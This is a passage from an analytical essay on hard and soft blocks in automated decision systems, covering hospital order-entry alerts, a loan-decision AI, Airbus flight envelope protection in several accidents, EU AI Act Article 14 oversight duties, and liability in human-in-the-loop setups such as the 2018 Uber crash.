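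A more recent comparison has the same weakness. *Head-to-Head Comparison of "Soft Stop" and "Hard Stop" alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 652-bed hospital that wanted to reduce testing for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that causes diarrhoea. Laxatives also cause diarrhoea, so a doctor may order the test for a patient whose loose stools come only from her medicine. Of 89 patients who tested positive, 35 had received laxatives in the previous 48 hours.

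The hospital first added a soft stop, an alert against ordering the test for patients on laxatives. For six months, a physician also contacted everyone who ignored the alert and asked them to cancel the test. Later the hospital replaced the alert with a hard stop that blocked the test for any patient on laxatives. Testing fell during the project. The hospital's standardized infection measure, which compares the number of reported infections with the number expected, did not change significantly after the soft stop but fell after the hard stop.

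Sonia and colleagues conclude that the hard stop worked and the soft stop didn't, even though a physician followed up with the people who ignored the soft stop. But this is a conference abstract about one hospital, which tried the alerts one after the other. The hard stop came after months of education and reminders that may have had a delayed effect, and the hospital's number of patient days also rose during the study.

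The infection measure has a bigger problem. US hospitals report an infection when a test comes back positive, so a hospital that does fewer tests will tend to report fewer infections even if just as many patients are ill. The share of tests that came back positive stayed about the same. If the block had mainly removed tests on people without the bacterium, that share should have risen. Some of those who tested positive probably carried the bacterium without being ill from it, so blocking tests on such patients may still have been right. To find out, the hospital would have to count the patients on laxatives who had a real infection and were treated late, and the abstract gives no such count.

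The hospital also had its own reason to want fewer positive tests, because high rates of hospital-acquired infections bring financial penalties. The block may still have been good for patients, since needless treatment doesn't help them. But a hospital shouldn't judge a restriction only by a number that the restriction automatically lowers and that the hospital has a financial incentive to lower.

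Some restrictions on testing have better evidence of safety. *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* (Devis, Catry and colleagues, 2024) includes a controlled trial with 5,707 patients in which doctors received training, feedback and rules against routine daily blood tests. The number of tests fell by 59% in the first year, under supervision, and by 48% in the second, without it. Mortality did not increase. The trial can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the training and feedback. Doctors can also order a skipped routine test later if the patient gets worse, whereas a patient who needs an antibiotic immediately may not be able to wait.

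The 2025 review by Bell and colleagues covers far more studies but is less informative about hard blocks. Of 69 studies of alerts that appear while a doctor is prescribing, 58 (84%) found better prescribing. The review groups alerts by whether they interrupt the doctor, so it puts alerts she can dismiss with a click in the same group as alerts she can't get past.

The studies were also weak on the whole. Only 13 were randomized trials, and only two of these reported hiding the group assignments from the people enrolling participants, so that they can't steer anyone into a particular group. Of the other 56, 12 accounted for seasonal changes, although hospitals see different illnesses in winter. The design seems to matter, because 50 of the 56 non-randomized studies (89%) reported a benefit, compared with 8 of the 13 randomized ones (62%).

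Few of the studies measured what happened to patients (10 according to the abstract, 11 according to the main text). Seven found a benefit, such as fewer falls or shorter stays. One found more infections after surgery, although its researchers considered the increase acceptable. For most alerts, then, there is evidence that doctors changed their orders but none on whether patients did better.

### How many overrides are justified

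Hospitals often consider hard stops because doctors ignore soft ones. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Many of the alerts were wrong or unimportant for the patient in question, so a high override rate does not necessarily mean that doctors were careless. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors checked patients' records to judge whether each override was appropriate, and they approved of between 29% and 100% of overrides, depending on the study.

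A hard block would stop appropriate overrides as well as inappropriate ones. In the break-even rule from the theory of shorter lists, appropriate overrides are the cases where a person corrects the filter's mistake. One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, covers several types of alert in outpatient care, and its override and approval rates can be used to calculate what a hard block would have done. The table shows the results per 100 alerts.

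| Subject of the alert | Overrides | Appropriate orders a hard block would stop | Inappropriate orders it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77 | 71 | 6 |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85 | 48 | 37 |
| Patient's age | 79 | 31 | 48 |
| Interaction between drugs | 60 | 7 | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78 | 9 | 69 |

A hard block would have worked poorly for drug allergies, because it would have stopped about 11 good orders for every bad one. The doctors often knew the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. A block looks much better for drug interactions and kidney function. The doctors overrode most of those alerts too, so a hospital that looked only at the number of overrides would have seen little difference between the best and worst candidates for a block.

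The result for one hospital may not apply to another, or even to another ward. In an intensive care study in the same review, doctors overrode 97% of the alerts about kidney function, and the raters approved of 88% of those overrides. For every 100 alerts, a hard block would have stopped about 85 appropriate orders and 12 inappropriate ones, roughly the reverse of the outpatient result. For interactions between drugs, approval ranged from none of the overrides in one study to 95% in another. The studies used different software and different criteria for an appropriate override, which probably explains part of this range. A hospital therefore needs to review its own overrides before it turns an alert into a hard block.

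The table counts all orders equally, although a patient whose allergy pill comes an hour late is harmed far less than one who gets twice the safe dose and may lose a kidney. Five of the 23 studies looked for injuries caused by drugs, and according to Poly and colleagues, all five found more of them when overrides were inappropriate. Leaving an alert soft therefore also harms patients, and a hospital has to weigh them against patients like the four in Strom's trial.

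The table has two other limitations. Raters in each study tended to agree with one another, but they judged an override partly by the reason the doctor gave, and "will monitor" was often an acceptable reason. If nobody then monitored the patient, the override was less appropriate than it looked. The studies also examined only the alerts that doctors overrode, so the figures leave out the harm a soft stop does when a doctor obeys a mistaken alert and withholds a drug the patient needs.

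### Workarounds

All these calculations assume that a doctor who meets a hard block gives up or phones somebody, but some find a way around it. Ten studies in Powers and colleagues' review asked about users' experience. Three of them found poor acceptance of hard stops and, as TechTarget reports, creative ways to dodge them.

One hospital made doctors state the aim of a patient's chemotherapy before they could finish a note. Doctors avoided the template that contained the question, and the hospital had no more records of the aim than before. In another case, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the threshold for an alert. In a third, many doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even if that produced a contradictory record.

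A doctor who avoids a template leaves a gap that anyone looking for the information will notice. A false value is harder to detect because it looks like a true one, and the next doctor may treat the patient according to it. The alert in Strom's trial made false entries possible because it let through any order that gave pneumonia prevention as the purpose. A doctor in a hurry could have typed that for a patient who needed the antibiotic for something else, leaving a false reason in the patient's record.

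Where staff accepted hard stops more readily, studies attributed this to user involvement, repeated redesign and quick responses to complaints. One study attributed it to how rarely the alert appeared, which makes sense because staff have less reason to find a way around a block that they seldom meet and that is usually right.

The loan officers who manipulated their customers' data, as described by Faas and colleagues, worked with a more restrictive system than any of these doctors. In *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) studied a loan consulting company where an AI system had taken over decisions that staff used to make. Employees could not influence how the system decided, or change or overrule its decisions. The study uses more than 60 interviews with employees and managers to examine how the employees protected their professional identity.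 It is therefore more relevant than the hospital studies to how much control people feel they have, but it covers only one company and has no comparison group.

Such manipulation puts false data in the records. Suppose the system refuses loans to anybody who earns less than €2,000 a month. A customer earns €1,950, and the loan officer has seen the letter confirming his pay rise next month. If she could override the system, she would approve the loan and write down why. Since she can't, she types €2,050, and the system approves it.

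The company's log now contains an income, a rule and a decision that follows correctly from them. It doesn't show an override, a reason or any sign that a person decided anything. Calculating the officer's share of responsibility from this log with Douer and Meyer's entropy ratio would give zero, because the recorded data fully determine the result, even though her judgment decided the outcome. Her position is the reverse of Elish's crumple zone, because she has real influence but nobody knows to hold her accountable for it.

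On the philosophical account used earlier, the officer is responsible for the loan, since she knowingly made the false entry that got it approved. If the customer fails to repay, though, an investigator will probably look for a fault in the model or decide that the company was unlucky. If somebody discovers the false entry, the officer may lose her job for falsifying records, even if lending to this customer was sensible. An honest colleague would have had to refuse him, so whether a customer gets a loan depends on which officer he sees.

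The false figures also hide the system's mistakes from the people who could correct them. Managers who check the log will find no complaints about the €2,000 limit and no refusals of customers who would have repaid. If the customer repays, his case will count as evidence about people who earn €2,050, and engineers who later use these records to improve the system will train it on false incomes. A hospital can count its overrides and ask pharmacists to judge them, as in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, but a company whose staff cannot override the system has no overrides to review.

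A company that doesn't want officers to overrule the system could still let them object. The officer would enter the true income, attach the letter about the pay rise and send the refusal to a manager who has the power to change it. This takes the manager's time, and the customer has to wait. But the company would know how often its officers disagree with the system and how often they turn out to be right, and the file would show who made the decision.

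## Flight control limits and aircraft accidents

The software in many airliners blocks some of pilots' commands. A pilot a few seconds from the ground has no time to consult anyone about a block, whereas a doctor who meets a hard stop can often phone a pharmacist. Flight recorders store both what the pilot commanded and how the aircraft responded, so investigators can often tell what a block did, which they couldn't do from a log that records only clicks on working buttons.

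In a **fly-by-wire** aircraft, the pilot's stick or control column sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. **Flight envelope protection** is software in those computers that keeps the aircraft within its safe range of speeds, angles and loads by limiting commands that would stall, overbank, overspeed or overstress it. A stall is a loss of lift, not an engine failure. Wings produce more lift as they meet the air at a steeper angle, called the **angle of attack**, but beyond a critical angle the air stops flowing smoothly over them and the aircraft drops.

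### Hard limits and soft limits

On an Airbus, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets the maximum the software permits. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (1999) contrasts these hard limits with the soft ones on the Boeing 777, where warnings go off and the controls become heavier near a limit, but a pilot can exceed it by pulling harder. The difference may have had a practical reason as well as one of principle. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) reports that unpublished research suggested extra resistance works poorly on a control that moves only a short distance, such as Airbus's sidestick.

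Captain Ron Rogers, writing for the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, wanted pilots to have the final say. He argued that designers who try to prevent pilot error may only replace it with their own, because nobody can foresee every emergency. He also cited a US regulation that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation and the final authority on it. If software can overrule pilots, the regulation makes them responsible for things they can't control.

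John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, defended hard limits in the Aviation Today article. A pilot about to hit a mountain only has to pull the stick fully back. The software then holds the best angle of attack, retracts the speed brakes and applies take-off thrust, and the pilot doesn't have to worry about stalling or breaking the aircraft. Rogers accepts that this can help, and thinks fly-by-wire might have made a difference when an American Airlines jet with conventional controls hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. Investigators calculated that a perfectly held angle of attack could have taken the jet 300 feet above the point of impact, but holding that angle by hand is difficult.

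Rogers and Lauber disagreed most about how hard a pilot should be allowed to pull back on the stick. Engineers measure the resulting load in g, and at 2.5 g the wings carry two and a half times the aircraft's weight. Airbus's software limits pilots to 2.5 g, although the structure has a 50% safety margin and should survive about 3.8 g. Rogers proposed a button on the stick that would allow 3 g when pressed once and 3.5 g when pressed twice. Lauber replied that another half g could turn an incipient stall into a full one, and that nobody had the data to train pilots to use such a button.

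Whether Lauber is right about the stall depends on speed. The highest load the wings can produce before they stall is roughly

maximum load in g = (speed / stall speed in level flight)²

An aircraft approaching a runway at 1.3 times its stall speed would stall at about 1.7 g, so the 2.5 g limit doesn't restrict it. At twice the stall speed the wings can produce 4 g, and the limit prevents the pilot from using all of that lift. The button would therefore matter mainly in a fast dive.

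In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP went into a dive over the Pacific. The crew had shut down one engine, and the autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit and disconnected. The aircraft fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 feet in two minutes. Forces of 5 g tore parts off the tail, but the crew regained control and landed in San Francisco. A hard limit on g-forces might have prevented the recovery and killed everyone on board. Lauber responded that an Airbus would have given up altitude to keep its speed, so the dive would not have started.

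Both could be right. Flight limits also change which situations arise, so one can't work out their coverage just by counting emergencies in aircraft without them.

### Situations the designers did not foresee

The fixed rule that blocks reverse thrust in the air also blocked it after a landing in Warsaw in September 1993. Rogers describes how an A320 landed on a wet runway and began to slide on a film of water. The software did not treat the aircraft as landed until both main wheels carried enough weight. Until then, the crew had no reverse thrust or other means of slowing down. By the time the wheels carried enough weight, there was too little runway left to stop.

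The rule worked as the engineers had written it, but they had not anticipated this landing. The investigators suggested looking into a way for pilots to override the software's criteria and use reverse thrust in an emergency. Airbus changed the rule so that the speed brakes extend slightly when one wheel carries weight, which presses the aircraft onto the runway. In 1999, pilots still had no override. The new rule should prevent a repeat of this accident, but an override might also help in other situations that the engineers did not anticipate.

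The F-16 fighter had a similar problem. Its designers had not predicted a type of deep stall, and its hard limits left pilots too little control to recover from it, so their last option was to eject. The F-16 later received a manual override.

Airlines sometimes limit engine thrust to save money, since lower thrust saves fuel and makes engines last longer. One airline limited each engine on its A319s to 22,000 pounds of thrust, although the aircraft was certified for 23,500. The extra thrust can help in windshear, a sudden change in the wind. In simulated take-offs through one type of windshear, a Boeing 777 lost an average of 380 feet with engines of 74,000 pounds' thrust and 200 feet with engines of 90,000. On the MD-90, pilots can get emergency thrust by pushing the levers through a bar. This soft block keeps the savings on ordinary flights, and Rogers makes a good case that pilots should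 always be able to override a limit set to save money in this way.

### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, an A320 took off from LaGuardia airport in New York and hit a flock of geese about two minutes later. The crew landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board got out. *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*, the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2010), records five serious injuries.

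With almost no thrust, the aircraft was slow and close to a stall. The software guarded against a pilot pulling back too hard, which could have dropped the aircraft onto the river. But a pilot also needs to raise the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent, which is called the flare. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), states that the protection "inhibited the flare".

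A thread on a pilots' forum, *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, quotes the NTSB's technical study of the landing. For the last two seconds the captain held the stick fully back, but the angle of attack stayed below the maximum the software was supposed to allow. The study attributes this to a software function that damps a slow rise and fall in the flight path, which weakened the aircraft's response to the stick below 100 feet. A contributor to the thread reasonably asks why this damping operates just above the surface, where the aircraft lands before any such oscillation can develop.

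The aircraft hit the water while descending at about 750 feet a minute. A fuller response to the stick might have made the landing gentler, but it is uncertain by how much. The captain could still steer, choose where to land and raise the nose to some extent. He lost only a small part of his control, the ability to raise the nose further, but he was trying to use it.

The NTSB traced the accident to the birds. It also found that pilots would benefit from learning that the software may weaken their commands in this mode, and it recommended such training at airlines that fly Airbuses (recommendation A-10-74). Training doesn't give pilots back any control, but it could help because a pilot who expects a weak response near the stall can try to keep more speed for the flare.

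### Qantas 72

Three months earlier, on 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains that one of the aircraft's three air data units began to send false values. Two minutes later, false angle-of-attack values caused the flight control computers to push the nose down.

The command lasted less than two seconds, but FlightGlobal reports that it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured, some seriously. The nose dropped again nearly three minutes later, less severely.

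This software took an action that the crew had not asked for, whereas a greyed-out button only prevents one. Nobody could have recognised the fault and overruled it in under two seconds, so the crew could only limit the consequences. According to passages from the ATSB report in a forum thread, *QANTAS Airbus A330-303, VH-QPA 7 October 2008*, the captain responded promptly and by the right amount, which helped limit the loss of altitude in the first dive to 690 feet. The crew then diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia.

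An aircraft carries three air data units so that a fault in one should do no harm. ATSB investigators found a flaw in how the computers processed the data. In a very specific situation, repeated false values from a single unit could push the nose down. The investigators listed Airbus as the owner of this safety issue, and Airbus redesigned the software. They didn't blame the pilots, as the public often does after an accident with an automated system. Recordings let them separate the pilots' actions from the computers' actions, and only the latter were at fault.

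Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) adds that this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours of A330s and the similar A340s. Investigators never found out why the unit sent false values. The redesign should stop the same pattern of bad data from causing another dive, but it doesn't prevent air data units from failing.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and their readings no longer agreed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system rejected the data, as its designers had intended. It also disconnected the autopilot and switched to **alternate law**, a mode with fewer protections.

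The pilot flying was startled and inadvertently pitched the nose up steeply. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic, and everyone on board died. The pilots had more freedom than usual, since the software was no longer preventing a stall. They could have recovered by lowering the nose early enough, but they didn't understand what was happening.

BEA's *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012), the French investigators' presentation of their final report, describes a sequence of causes that began with the blocked probes and the change to alternate law. The crew then made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, failed to connect the missing airspeeds with the right procedure, and were slow to notice that they had left their flight path. Hürriyet Daily News' *Human, technical errors caused Rio-Paris crash* quotes the BEA as saying that it would not have made recommendations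 about systems and training if it had thought the crew alone were at fault.

Accidents followed both when the Qantas computers acted on false data and when the Air France computers discarded it. More reliable sensors would have helped each crew, but adding sensors of the same type might not, because a single event, such as icing, can affect several at once. Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) states that the protections survive any single failure but that certain multiple failures can disable them. Rogers mentions a comparable case in which lightning welded both angle-of-attack sensors on an aircraft.

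The crew had notice that their protections had changed. Seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the copilot who wasn't flying said that they had lost the speeds, and then "alternate law protections". But a pilot can't tell from those words how close the aircraft is to a stall, or that a familiar movement of the stick has become dangerous. Pulling the stick fully back is Airbus's recommended escape from terrain in normal law, but it can cause a stall in alternate law. The Flight Safety Foundation described the flying pilot's command as inadvertent, which suggests that he wasn't relying on a protection he no longer had.

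Researchers at Delft University of Technology have looked for clearer ways to show pilots an aircraft's limits. In *Evaluation of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection*, van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues note that pilots don't always understand what envelope protection systems are doing, and they tested a stick that pushes back as the aircraft nears a limit. de Rooij, Van Baelen and colleagues added marks to the main flight display that show the limits on speed, load, bank and angle of attack. Fifteen Airbus pilots and one instructor used this display to fly simulated approaches in alternate law. Such a display would continuously show pilots how close they are to each limit, which is more useful than a single message that a mode has changed.

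### Would an off switch have helped?

Rogers wanted pilots to have a quick way to disable any protection. The 777 has a guarded switch on the overhead panel that shuts off its main flight control computers and connects the pilot's controls more directly to the control surfaces. In 1999, Airbus had nothing equivalent. On the Embraer EMB-145, a single button on the control yoke disables the autopilot, the elevator trim and the device that automatically pushes the nose down to prevent a stall.

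A switch to turn off the limits would not have helped in the first Qantas dive, which ended too quickly for the crew to use it. It might have prevented the second dive, nearly three minutes later, but only if the crew had worked out which system was at fault. On the Hudson, the captain would have had only seconds to reach for the switch, and using it would have removed his stall protection when he was most likely to need it. On the flight over the Atlantic, stall protection had already been lost.

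An off switch is therefore most useful against a fault that persists or returns. For a fault that lasts two seconds, the designers have to prevent the software from acting on bad data. An off button on the yoke is quicker to reach than a guarded overhead switch, but also easier to press by mistake. Lauber's objection about training applies to both, because a pilot who has never flown without the protections may handle the aircraft badly after turning them off.

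### Tests and pilots' preferences

The pilots' union compared hard and soft limits in real aircraft. Its evaluation pilots flew an A330-200 in Toulouse and a 777-300 in Seattle, and practised pulling up as if they were about to hit the ground. Neither design had a distinct advantage when the pilots made a fixed control input, but when they aimed for a target and corrected as they went, they reached it faster and more consistently in the Airbus. They also needed no special training to use the Airbus's full-back-stick procedure.

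The evaluation team nevertheless preferred soft limits. Rogers calls this a subjective judgement, based on the idea that a pilot might need the aircraft's full performance in a situation the designers hadn't foreseen. The union had argued against hard limits, so its finding in favour of them is more credible than the same finding from Airbus would be. But the test couldn't settle the disagreement, because Airbus had designed its software for exactly this manoeuvre and the team couldn't test an emergency that nobody had thought of.

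Simulator studies could test hard and soft limits with many more pilots, but they would have the same difficulty with unforeseen emergencies. In *FAA Fly-By-Wire Research Program*, Lotterio, McMahon and colleagues (2016) examined how well hard limits work and whether they leave pilots enough authority. The study used five test pilots, who are better prepared for unusual situations than the ordinary airline pilots Lauber had in mind.

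Tenney, Rogers and Pew (1995), in *Pilot Opinions on High Level Flight Deck Automation Issues*, surveyed 132 airline pilots for NASA. Of these, 46 flew the Airbus A320, whose limits they couldn't override; 47 flew the Boeing 747-400, whose system advised them without restricting them; and 39 flew the MD-11. The pilots generally liked their automation and wanted more of it, but had reservations about systems that act entirely on their own. They saw the most promise, and the fewest disadvantages, in moving from manual control to control shared by pilot and automation. They also wanted automation to be simple, reliable and predictable.

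That preference for help over replacement doesn't necessarily favour soft limits. An Airbus pilot still flies the aircraft, and a hard limit may be more predictable than one that depends on how hard she pulls. Comparing the groups in this survey is a poor way to find out whether pilots come to like hard limits after flying with them. First officers made up 89% of the 747 pilots and 50% of the A320 pilots, so a difference in opinion could come from rank or experience instead of the aircraft.

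### Accidents that never happened

Accident reports show in detail how a limit can do harm, but they can't show how many accidents the limits have prevented, because investigators have no way to examine a stall that never happened. The Qantas dive is one known failure of its kind in 28 million flight hours. Judging whether that is an acceptable failure rate would require knowing how many stalls and overstressed wings the limits prevented in the same hours.

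In its 2023 article, Airbus claims that the rate of accidents involving loss of control in flight has fallen by 89% for the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection. Airbus' *Flight Ops* gives a 90% reduction from the third generation of airliners to the fourth, and attributes it to the protections. But Airbus has an interest in the result, and newer aircraft have other improvements, such as better displays and warnings. Their crews may also have had better training.

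Even if the protections caused the whole reduction, the figure wouldn't show that hard limits are better than soft ones. Airbus's list of aircraft with envelope protection includes the Boeing 777, whose limits a pilot can exceed.

Airlines could learn more about these limits from ordinary flights, because flight data can show when a limit stopped or weakened a pilot's command. Investigators could recreate a sample of these events in a simulator to see what would have happened without the limit. Many pilots would probably have corrected the problem themselves, so counting the events alone would overstate the benefit. The same records would also reveal cases in which the software limited a reasonable command, as it did over the Hudson, before an accident does.

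## Law and practice for overseers of driverless cars and AI agents

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include some that employers and police forces use, and some that keep products safe. Overseers of AI systems in the EU will not get the final authority that US rules give a pilot in command.

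### What Article 14 requires

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what a system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
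- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The supplier can build these measures into the system or leave some to the organisation that uses it. The article sets no minimum number of options, so whether an interface complies depends on what its options do.

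The drone example illustrates these requirements, although real drones would mainly come under aviation law. If the software offers only "land immediately", the overseer can click it or ignore it. Ignoring it disregards the output, which may be enough because the article says "disregard, override or reverse". The stop requirement is harder to meet. Doing nothing meets it only if the drone then hovers safely. Otherwise the interface also needs a working stop button, so the one-button interface in the drone experiment would probably have failed this requirement.

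An overseer who can choose only between "land immediately" and "fly left" can reject either one, but has no safe option if both are wrong. An interface with one suggestion and a reliable stop button therefore fits the article better than one with two suggestions and no stop button.

The filter that greys out the other four buttons also produces an output, the classification of those actions as unsafe. If the filter is itself a high-risk AI system, or part of one, the overseer should be able to override that output too. A soft block allows this, but a hard block prevents it, however many buttons remain. The filter's supplier could argue that overriding a well-tested safety limit is neither appropriate nor proportionate. This argument is good if the filter almost never errs, but weaker if it removes the right action in 5% of emergencies. Courts have not yet decided between these readings.

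Whether a filter is high-risk can depend on whether it is a "safety component", a term that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined. A component now has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A filter that greys out dangerous actions clearly qualifies. One that shortens a list only to save the overseer time does not, but the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people, so a time-saving filter could still count if it hid the only safe button.

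For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the law requires a second overseer instead of giving one overseer more options. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have verified it separately. If each would wrongly confirm one false match in ten, and their errors were independent, both would confirm one in a hundred. The real figure is probably higher, because they look at the same match and a blurred photograph may well mislead them both. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police and border control where they consider it disproportionate to require two people.

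### Later dates and exceptions

None of these duties applies yet. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but lawmakers postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product.

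A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company whose interface lacks a proper stop button therefore has a reason not to change the interface.

Article 14 of the AI Act will not apply directly to driverless cars. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the EU's vehicle safety regulation, one of the product laws that the Act mostly leaves to each sector's own rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 109* page, the Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components in vehicles. It could do so and still adopt weaker rules, so this wording alone does not guarantee a remote overseer a stop button.

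Aviation law has a similar arrangement. The 2026 regulation also moved machinery into this group, but with a firmer instruction that the Commission must write the relevant requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The overseer of a factory robot may therefore have clearer rights than the overseer of a robot taxi.

### Can oversight rules do harm?

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. A public agency might get approval for unreliable software by promising that a person will check its output, even though that person has no realistic chance of correcting it. Similarly, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that employees whose job is to approve a decision that software has already made add only a "veneer of human oversight" to an automatic process.

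Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control, which prevents failures before or during operation, from oversight, which often only detects or repairs them. On their account, oversight can prevent harm only if somebody can also exercise control, so an overseer who sees a crash coming but has no way to intervene can only report it afterwards.

A working override is not enough either. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) gives the example of Polish job centres, which from 2014 to 2019 used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change a person's category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

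The software gave these advisers a soft block at most, and a manager's ban turned it into a hard one. An inspector who examined only the software would have found the override and concluded that advisers were free to use it. To check, the inspector would have had to ask the advisers or count how often they changed a category in each office. As a precaution, the *TechDispatch* recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself.

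Green's criticism is strongest where a person's presence replaces a proper test of the system. The AI Act does not officially allow this, since Article 14 is one of several requirements and particularly covers risks that remain after a company has met the others. Without the article, companies could also sell high-risk systems with no way to stop them. The criticism is therefore a better argument for checking whether overseers can do their job than for abolishing the requirement to have them.

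### Classifying setups by what the person can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* proposes that regulators distinguish between kinds of oversight, which it defines using the theory of computation. It treats the whole process as a program that sometimes consults a person. A question to the person is "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, and the power to stop the program does not make a question real.

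A route planner in a car shows how the classification works:

| Setup | Real questions | What the route planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Shows one route, which the driver accepts or rejects |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Shows several routes, from which the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one | Works out the route with the driver, who makes choices throughout |

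An overseer with one working button is therefore a trivial monitor, while overseers with two, four or six buttons all perform an endpoint action. The boundary between these classes matches the point at which participants in the drone experiment felt less responsible. But the classification ranks an overseer with two buttons the same as one with a thousand. Like the entropy ratio, it also misses a pseudo-choice if the output is defined as the action rather than its result.

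How an interface presents the choice also matters. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish between 2²⁰ routes, or more than a million. A program could in principle list all of them and let the driver pick one, which would count as an endpoint action under the classification. The driver couldn't read that many routes but could answer twenty questions, so a short list at each step may give a person more real influence than one enormous list at the end.

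The paper argues that trivial monitoring cannot satisfy a law that requires "effective" oversight, and that lawmakers should encourage involved interaction. The first claim seems too strong. An overseer who can only stop a system may still prevent a serious accident, as the paper accepts, and a stop button is among Article 14's requirements. The problem is more likely that she has nothing to do until something goes wrong, and by then has stopped paying attention.

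Courts can also consider how people use an interface, not just what it allows. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, a person at the end of the process formally had the power to decide. According to the paper, the courts still treated that person as if they were only monitoring the process. A company would probably get little legal protection from adding a second button that its staff never press.

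### Assigning responsibility

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* describes a trade-off, which it calls unavoidable, between seeing how software reached a result and identifying a person's part in a failure. If the software asks her many questions, the record shows more of how it reached the result, but it is harder to tell which answer caused the failure. If she only approves the result at the end, her part is clear, but how the software reached it is opaque.

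An investigator who has the software and its records can sometimes test whether a driver's answer caused a crash by running the process again with that answer changed. If the car still hits the wall when "shorter distance" is changed to "fewer stops", the original answer did not cause the crash. This test may not work for a long exchange in which every answer changes what the software asks next, and it works less well for software that behaves differently on each run. It also requires the company to hand over its software.

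The paper draws on British judgments about asbestos for cases in which nobody can identify the cause. Workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could prove whose fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. A court could similarly divide liability among an overseer, her employer and the maker of the filter according to how much each had added to the risk.

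Dividing liability in proportion to risk requires something to measure, and oversight has no obvious equivalent to years of exposure. A court could use the entropy ratio, but that ratio does not distinguish a real choice from a pseudo-choice. The court would do better to establish what each button would have done, and to divide liability by risk only if the records do not show this.

The paper argues that the overseer should be fully liable only if she acted maliciously or with serious negligence. Even in those cases, it holds designers responsible for failing to build in checks on what she could do.

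### Driverless cars

In March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* reconstructs the last seconds from the official accident report:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The employee was looking down, allegedly at her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The software first detected the pedestrian |
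| Next 4.1 seconds | It classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 seconds | It first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 seconds | It gave the employee her first warning |
| 0.02 seconds | She took the wheel |

Nobody had programmed the software to recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The employee had to hover her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake, because touching either would have switched off the self-driving mode. By then the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, during which she had nothing to do.

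The paper classes this as trivial monitoring, which is odd, because she could do anything a driver could, including steer. She had no useful warning and, at the critical moment, did not know what was on the road. Her lack of awareness may have been her own fault if she was watching her phone. But Uber had given her a task that few people could do well for long, and she, not the company, bore the criminal liability.

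A remote overseer of a fleet may have no steering wheel and be able to choose only from the courses of action that a car sends her. Suppose a car stops at some roadworks and offers her "wait", "turn round" and "pass on the left". She picks the third, and the car hits a worker who was standing outside the camera's view. The log records the decision as hers. But the car proposed the manoeuvre and its camera gave her the only view she had, so the company that designed the car should bear much of the responsibility.

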